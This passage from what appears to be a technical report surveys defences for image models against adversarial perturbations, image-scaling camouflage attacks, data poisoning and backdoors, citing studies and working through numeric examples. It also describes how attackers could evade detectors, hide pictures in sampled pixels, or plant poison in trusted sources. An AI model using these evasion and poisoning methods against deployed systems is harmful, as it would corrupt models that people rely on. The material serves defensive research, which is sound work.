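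Chen and Xu (2024), in *Robust and Efficient Adversarial Defense in SNNs*, tested routing on spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses to save power. Their detector purifies each image and measures the largest change to any pixel. If the change exceeds a threshold, the classifier receives the purified image; otherwise it receives the original. The table compares purifying every image with routing, under Carlini and Wagner's attack.

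| Dataset | Clean images flagged | Attacks flagged | Clean accuracy, purify all / routed | Accuracy under attack, purify all / routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2% | 100% | 90.0% / 94.9% | 90.8% / 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96% | 89.1% / 93.2% | 83.7% / 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6% | 95% | 67.0% / 70.3% | 56.3% / 52.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 24% | 93% | 43.9% / 48.1% | 38.2% / 32.1% |

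Routing raised clean accuracy by 3 to 5 points on every dataset, even on Tiny ImageNet, where the detector flagged almost a quarter of the clean images. On the last three datasets, accuracy under attack fell by nearly as much as the share of attacks the detector missed, so almost every missed image must have fooled the classifier. If a mistake caused by an attack is 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, routing on Tiny ImageNet is better than purifying every image only if fewer than about 0.7% of images are attacked.

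This design preserves image detail but doesn't save computing time, because the detector has to purify every image to decide whether to use the purified copy. Chen and Xu report no attack aimed at the detector. If an attacker crafted an image so that the purifier's changes stayed below the threshold, the detector would pass the original image to the classifier.

*One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) assesses images in batches. It uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy to measure how much a batch differs from clean images, and trains a denoiser with the same statistic. A batch that looks clean goes directly to the classifier, and any other batch goes through the denoiser first. A batch gives the detector more evidence than a single image, but only if the attacker has altered many of the images in it. If one image in 10,000 is manipulated, a batch of 100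 will almost never contain more than one, and the 99 clean images will dilute that image's effect on the statistic. A defender should therefore test this kind of detector on mostly clean batches, and against an attacker who tries to keep the statistic low.

### A purifier that leaves clean images alone

Routing would be unnecessary if the purifier itself barely changed clean images. Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, trained a purifier on pairs consisting of an attacked image x₀ and its clean original x₁. The network sees points on the straight line between them,

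xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t · x₁,

and learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. To purify an image, the software starts from the image it received and takes small steps in the predicted direction. The training attacks range from very faint to strong, so the network also learns that an image with almost no perturbation needs almost no change.

One version of the purifier was trained on a standard gradient attack called PGD. With it, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 96.0%, compared with 95.8% with no defence and 90.0% with DiffPure. Accuracy was 92.2% against PGD attackers who did not know about the purifier, but only 1.2% against a strong attack optimised through the purifier.

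Another version adds random noise and needs no examples of attacks. It kept 43.1% accuracy against the same informed attack, but its accuracy on clean images was 89.6%, so most of the usual loss of accuracy on clean images had returned. If the attacker could submit each image ten times, the classifier was right all ten times on only 21.9% of images.

The version trained on attacks spares clean images because it has learned to recognise particular perturbations, so it shares some of a detector's weaknesses. On CIFAR-100, a purifier trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack kept 75.5% accuracy against that attack but only 28.7% against PGD. Collaert and colleagues also used the size of the first predicted step to detect attacks. This caught PGD attacks almost perfectly but generally did worse than an existing detector on Carlini and Wagner's fainter perturbations, and neither attacker knew about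 it. Like LightShed, this approach suits a defender who knows which tool the attacker uses. An attacker who can disguise a perturbation as natural variation may escape it, as happened with the estimated noise levels on shop pages.

### Training the model on transformed images

Training the model on transformed images can recover some of the clean-image accuracy lost to unfamiliar distortions, such as banding, blur or patchwork.

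In their ImageNet tests, Guo and colleagues trained a separate network for most of their transformations. Retraining brought clean accuracy with quilting to about 70%, compared with about 76% for the ordinary network on untouched images. Averaging the predictions from one quilted copy and ten copies rebuilt by total variation minimisation raised clean accuracy to 72.4%, less than 4 points below the ordinary network, but required eleven transformed copies of each image.

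The protection depended on which network the attacker had. Attacks computed against the ordinary network left the retrained quilting network with 64% to 66% accuracy. When the attacker had a copy of the retrained network, accuracy was between 31% and 40%. Retraining lowers the clean cost c but doesn't ensure a low residual share r. Gao and colleagues' argument about random transformations supports the same conclusion.

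The cost of retraining depends mostly on the transformation. A typical ImageNet training run makes about 90 passes through 1.2 million images. Guo and colleagues transformed each random crop just before feeding it to the network, which would mean about 108 million transformations in such a run. JPEG compression would add little to the cost. A diffusion purifier that takes one GPU-second per image, as in the OVEN test, would need 30,000 GPU-hours, or about $60,000 at the price assumed earlier. Purifying each image once and saving the result would take about 333 GPU-hours, but the network would train on less varied images.

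Developers of large vision-language models can instead fine-tune part of the model or add a small network, as Zhang and colleagues did for compressed images. Customers who can use the model only through a web service usually can't do either. If a defender retrains the model and later drops the purifier or changes its strength, the model will again receive images unlike those it was trained on, so the defender should keep the earlier version of the model.

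### Fixing the step that attackers exploit

A transformation applied to every image can have very little downside if it is designed to stop one known attack. In the camouflage attack described at the start of this report, for example, the attacker hides one picture inside another, and the hidden picture appears when software shrinks the image.

Suppose the software shrinks a 6 × 6 image to 2 × 2, so that each block of nine pixels becomes one. The original is light grey, with a value of 200 everywhere, and the attacker changes four pixels:

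```
200  200  200 | 200  200  200
200    0  200 | 200  255  200
200  200  200 | 200  200  200
--------------+--------------
200  200  200 | 200  200  200
200  255  200 | 200    0  200
200  200  200 | 200  200  200
```

The simplest way to shrink an image, nearest-neighbour sampling, copies one pixel from each block of nine. If it copies the middle one, the result is a black-and-white chequerboard, although 32 of the 36 original pixels are still grey. Area averaging takes the mean of all the pixels in each block. A block with a black pixel becomes (8 × 200 + 0)/9 = 178, and a block with a white one becomes (8 × 200 + 255)/9 = 206. The result is still a pale square with slight variations in shade.

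The attack gets easier as the image gets larger. When software shrinks a photograph from 2,240 to 224 pixels on each side, each output pixel corresponds to 100 input pixels. Nearest-neighbour sampling reads one of them, and bilinear scaling, which blends neighbouring pixels, reads four in some widely used libraries, however large the photograph is. The attacker can put the hidden picture in those pixels and leave the other 96% of the photograph unchanged.

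*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traced image-scaling attacks to a mismatch between how much the software shrinks an image and how many pixels it reads. The remedy is area averaging, or a library that reads a wider area as the shrinking factor grows. For developers who can't change the scaling method, the paper proposed a filter that uses neighbouring pixels to rebuild those the software will sample, before the image is scaled.

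When area averaging shrinks an image by a factor of ten in each dimension, turning one pixel from black to white changes the output pixel by only 2.55 steps out of 255. To move the output pixel by 100 steps, the attacker must change the pixels in its block by at least 100 steps on average. A person looking at the original file would then see the hidden picture too. This follows from the arithmetic of averaging, so knowing about the defence doesn't help the attacker.

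Averaging adds little work because the software has to shrink the image anyway. It reads every pixel, but the program that opens the file already does that. A model trained with another scaling method may lose a little accuracy, but the developer can measure the loss and usually reduce it by fine-tuning. Because c is close to zero, treating every image is worthwhile even if attacks are very rare, and a detector would only add overhead.

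Safe scaling stops only image-scaling attacks. A sticker survives the averaging because it covers whole blocks of pixels, a smooth perturbation spread over the image also survives, and a false caption is unaffected. Few other manipulations rely on so specific a flaw. But defenders have no reason to remain exposed to image-scaling attacks, or to accept a large loss of performance on clean images to prevent them.

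### Sorting images by source

A defender can also decide which images to transform by where they came from. This requires reliable records. In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies published *AI Data Security*, which advises organisations to use reliable sources, track the origin of their data, and use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues likewise recommends checking web downloads against published hashes. This guidance concerns data security in general, but the same records would let a defender sort images into tiers:

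| Source | Example | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Photographs from the company's own cameras, hashed at capture | Safe scaling only |
| Known supplier | A licensed picture library with signed files | Inspect a sample, and transform the batch if anything looks wrong |
| Unverified | Web pages and public uploads | Full transformation |

Sorting images by source works like a detector that doesn't use pixel data. In the million-image example, suppose 100,000 images are unverified and 90 of the 100 poisoned images are among them. Transforming only the unverified images gives a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of about 10%. This false positive rate is ten times that of the detector in the earlier example, but sorting needs only a database lookup, and an attacker can't get around it by adjusting pixels.

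The attacker must instead get poisoned images into a trusted source. They can buy a lapsed web domain, as described earlier. An employee may plant images, or an intruder may steal a supplier's signing key. A supplier may itself have collected pictures from the open web, in which case the signature shows who supplied the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture was safe. Even a camera that nobody has tampered with can photograph a stop sign with a trigger sticker on it.

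Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows when someone will copy Wikipedia for a dataset can make a malicious edit just beforehand. Moderators may remove the edit within minutes, but it stays in the copy. A defender can reduce this risk by waiting before accepting new material, or by using only pages that have not changed for some time.

Treating sources differently can also cause a model to learn false associations. If most of the truck pictures come from the web and most of the cat pictures from the company's own cameras, the smooth texture that a purifier leaves will appear mostly on trucks. The model may learn to associate smoothness with trucks and then misclassify a blurry cat. The defender can check how each class divides between the tiers and, if the split is uneven, transform a random share of the trusted images as well, though this gives up some of the benefit of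 leaving them unchanged.

The benefit of separating verified images from unverified ones depends on how many are verified. A factory that inspects parts with its own cameras might leave nearly every image unchanged, while an agent that browses the open web would have to treat nearly every image as unverified and transform it. In either case, good records of where images came from let the defender find and remove everything from a source that later turns out to be compromised.

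### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that removing a backdoor doesn't always require detecting it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Its method doesn't transform images, but queries a suspect model in a way that makes the model's hidden behaviour irrelevant.

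One example is a program that adds numbers on a clock face, where the total wraps round after a fixed maximum. The program gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u, runs the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then runs it again to add the two results. The u cancels out. The chance that any of the three calls fails is at most 45%, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer gives the right total almost every time. This corrects the errors without identifying the inputs that cause them.

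*Local mitigation* applies this idea to one input at a time. Suppose the correct outputs follow a straight line, y = 2x + 1, and an attacker has corrupted the model's output at x = 10. The defender instead queries the model at two random inputs, say 3 and 5, and gets 7 and 11. The line through those points gives 21 at x = 10, without using the corrupted output. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, in case some of those outputs are also corrupted. For inputs made of many numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues choose random points that lie on a line with the original input, each distributed like an ordinary input. They also extend the method from straight lines to polynomials, which can describe curves.

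*Global mitigation* produces a whole new model. The version in the paper handles inputs made of yes-or-no values and assumes that the correct answers are a weighted sum of simple patterns, none with a very small weight. The defender queries the suspect model to find the important patterns, then estimates their weights from trusted labelled examples. A backdoor that changes few answers can't add or remove an important pattern, so the new model is almost independent of the attacker's choices. For some kinds of function, such as shallow decision trees, this takes much less computation than the best known methods for learning from examples alone.

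These guarantees hold even if the supplier was dishonest. The suspect model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can check with random test examples. More importantly, the true labelling function (the rule that connects inputs to correct answers) must be close to the required form, and the inputs must be spread evenly over a known set, such as all possible strings of yes-or-no values.

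Photographs don't fit these conditions. They make up a tiny and irregular part of all possible pixel arrangements, and most points on a line through two photographs look like double exposures. Nobody has shown that "contains a cat" is close to a low-degree polynomial in the pixel values, or to a sum of a few heavy patterns.

The accuracy requirements are also severe. In the basic local method, the model's error on ordinary inputs must be at least 20n times smaller than the error allowed in the final answer, where n is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the model's error would have to be more than 60,000 times smaller. In the global method with yes-or-no answers, if the smallest pattern weight is 0.1, the guarantee covers only models that are wrong on at most about 0.007% of inputs.

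Backdoor removal needs the labelling function to have some structure. If the correct labels followed no pattern, answers at other inputs would reveal nothing about the correct label for a given input, and the suspect model would be no more useful than a set of labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that removing a backdoor would then save almost nothing compared with training a new model.

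Their analysis also helps explain why ordinary image transformations can fail against backdoors. Compressing, shifting or adding noise to an image produces another image close to the original, and an attacker can train a backdoor to work on all such nearby images, as with the physical attack in the REFINE tests. The methods of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem because their random queries are usually far from the corrupted input. REFINE's output remapping also moves images far from their originals, but it has no comparable proof.

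Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether common kinds of real-world data have a structure that would allow such queries, and whether access to a model's weights would help. Using them for image recognition would first require a way to work out one photograph's label from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen photographs.
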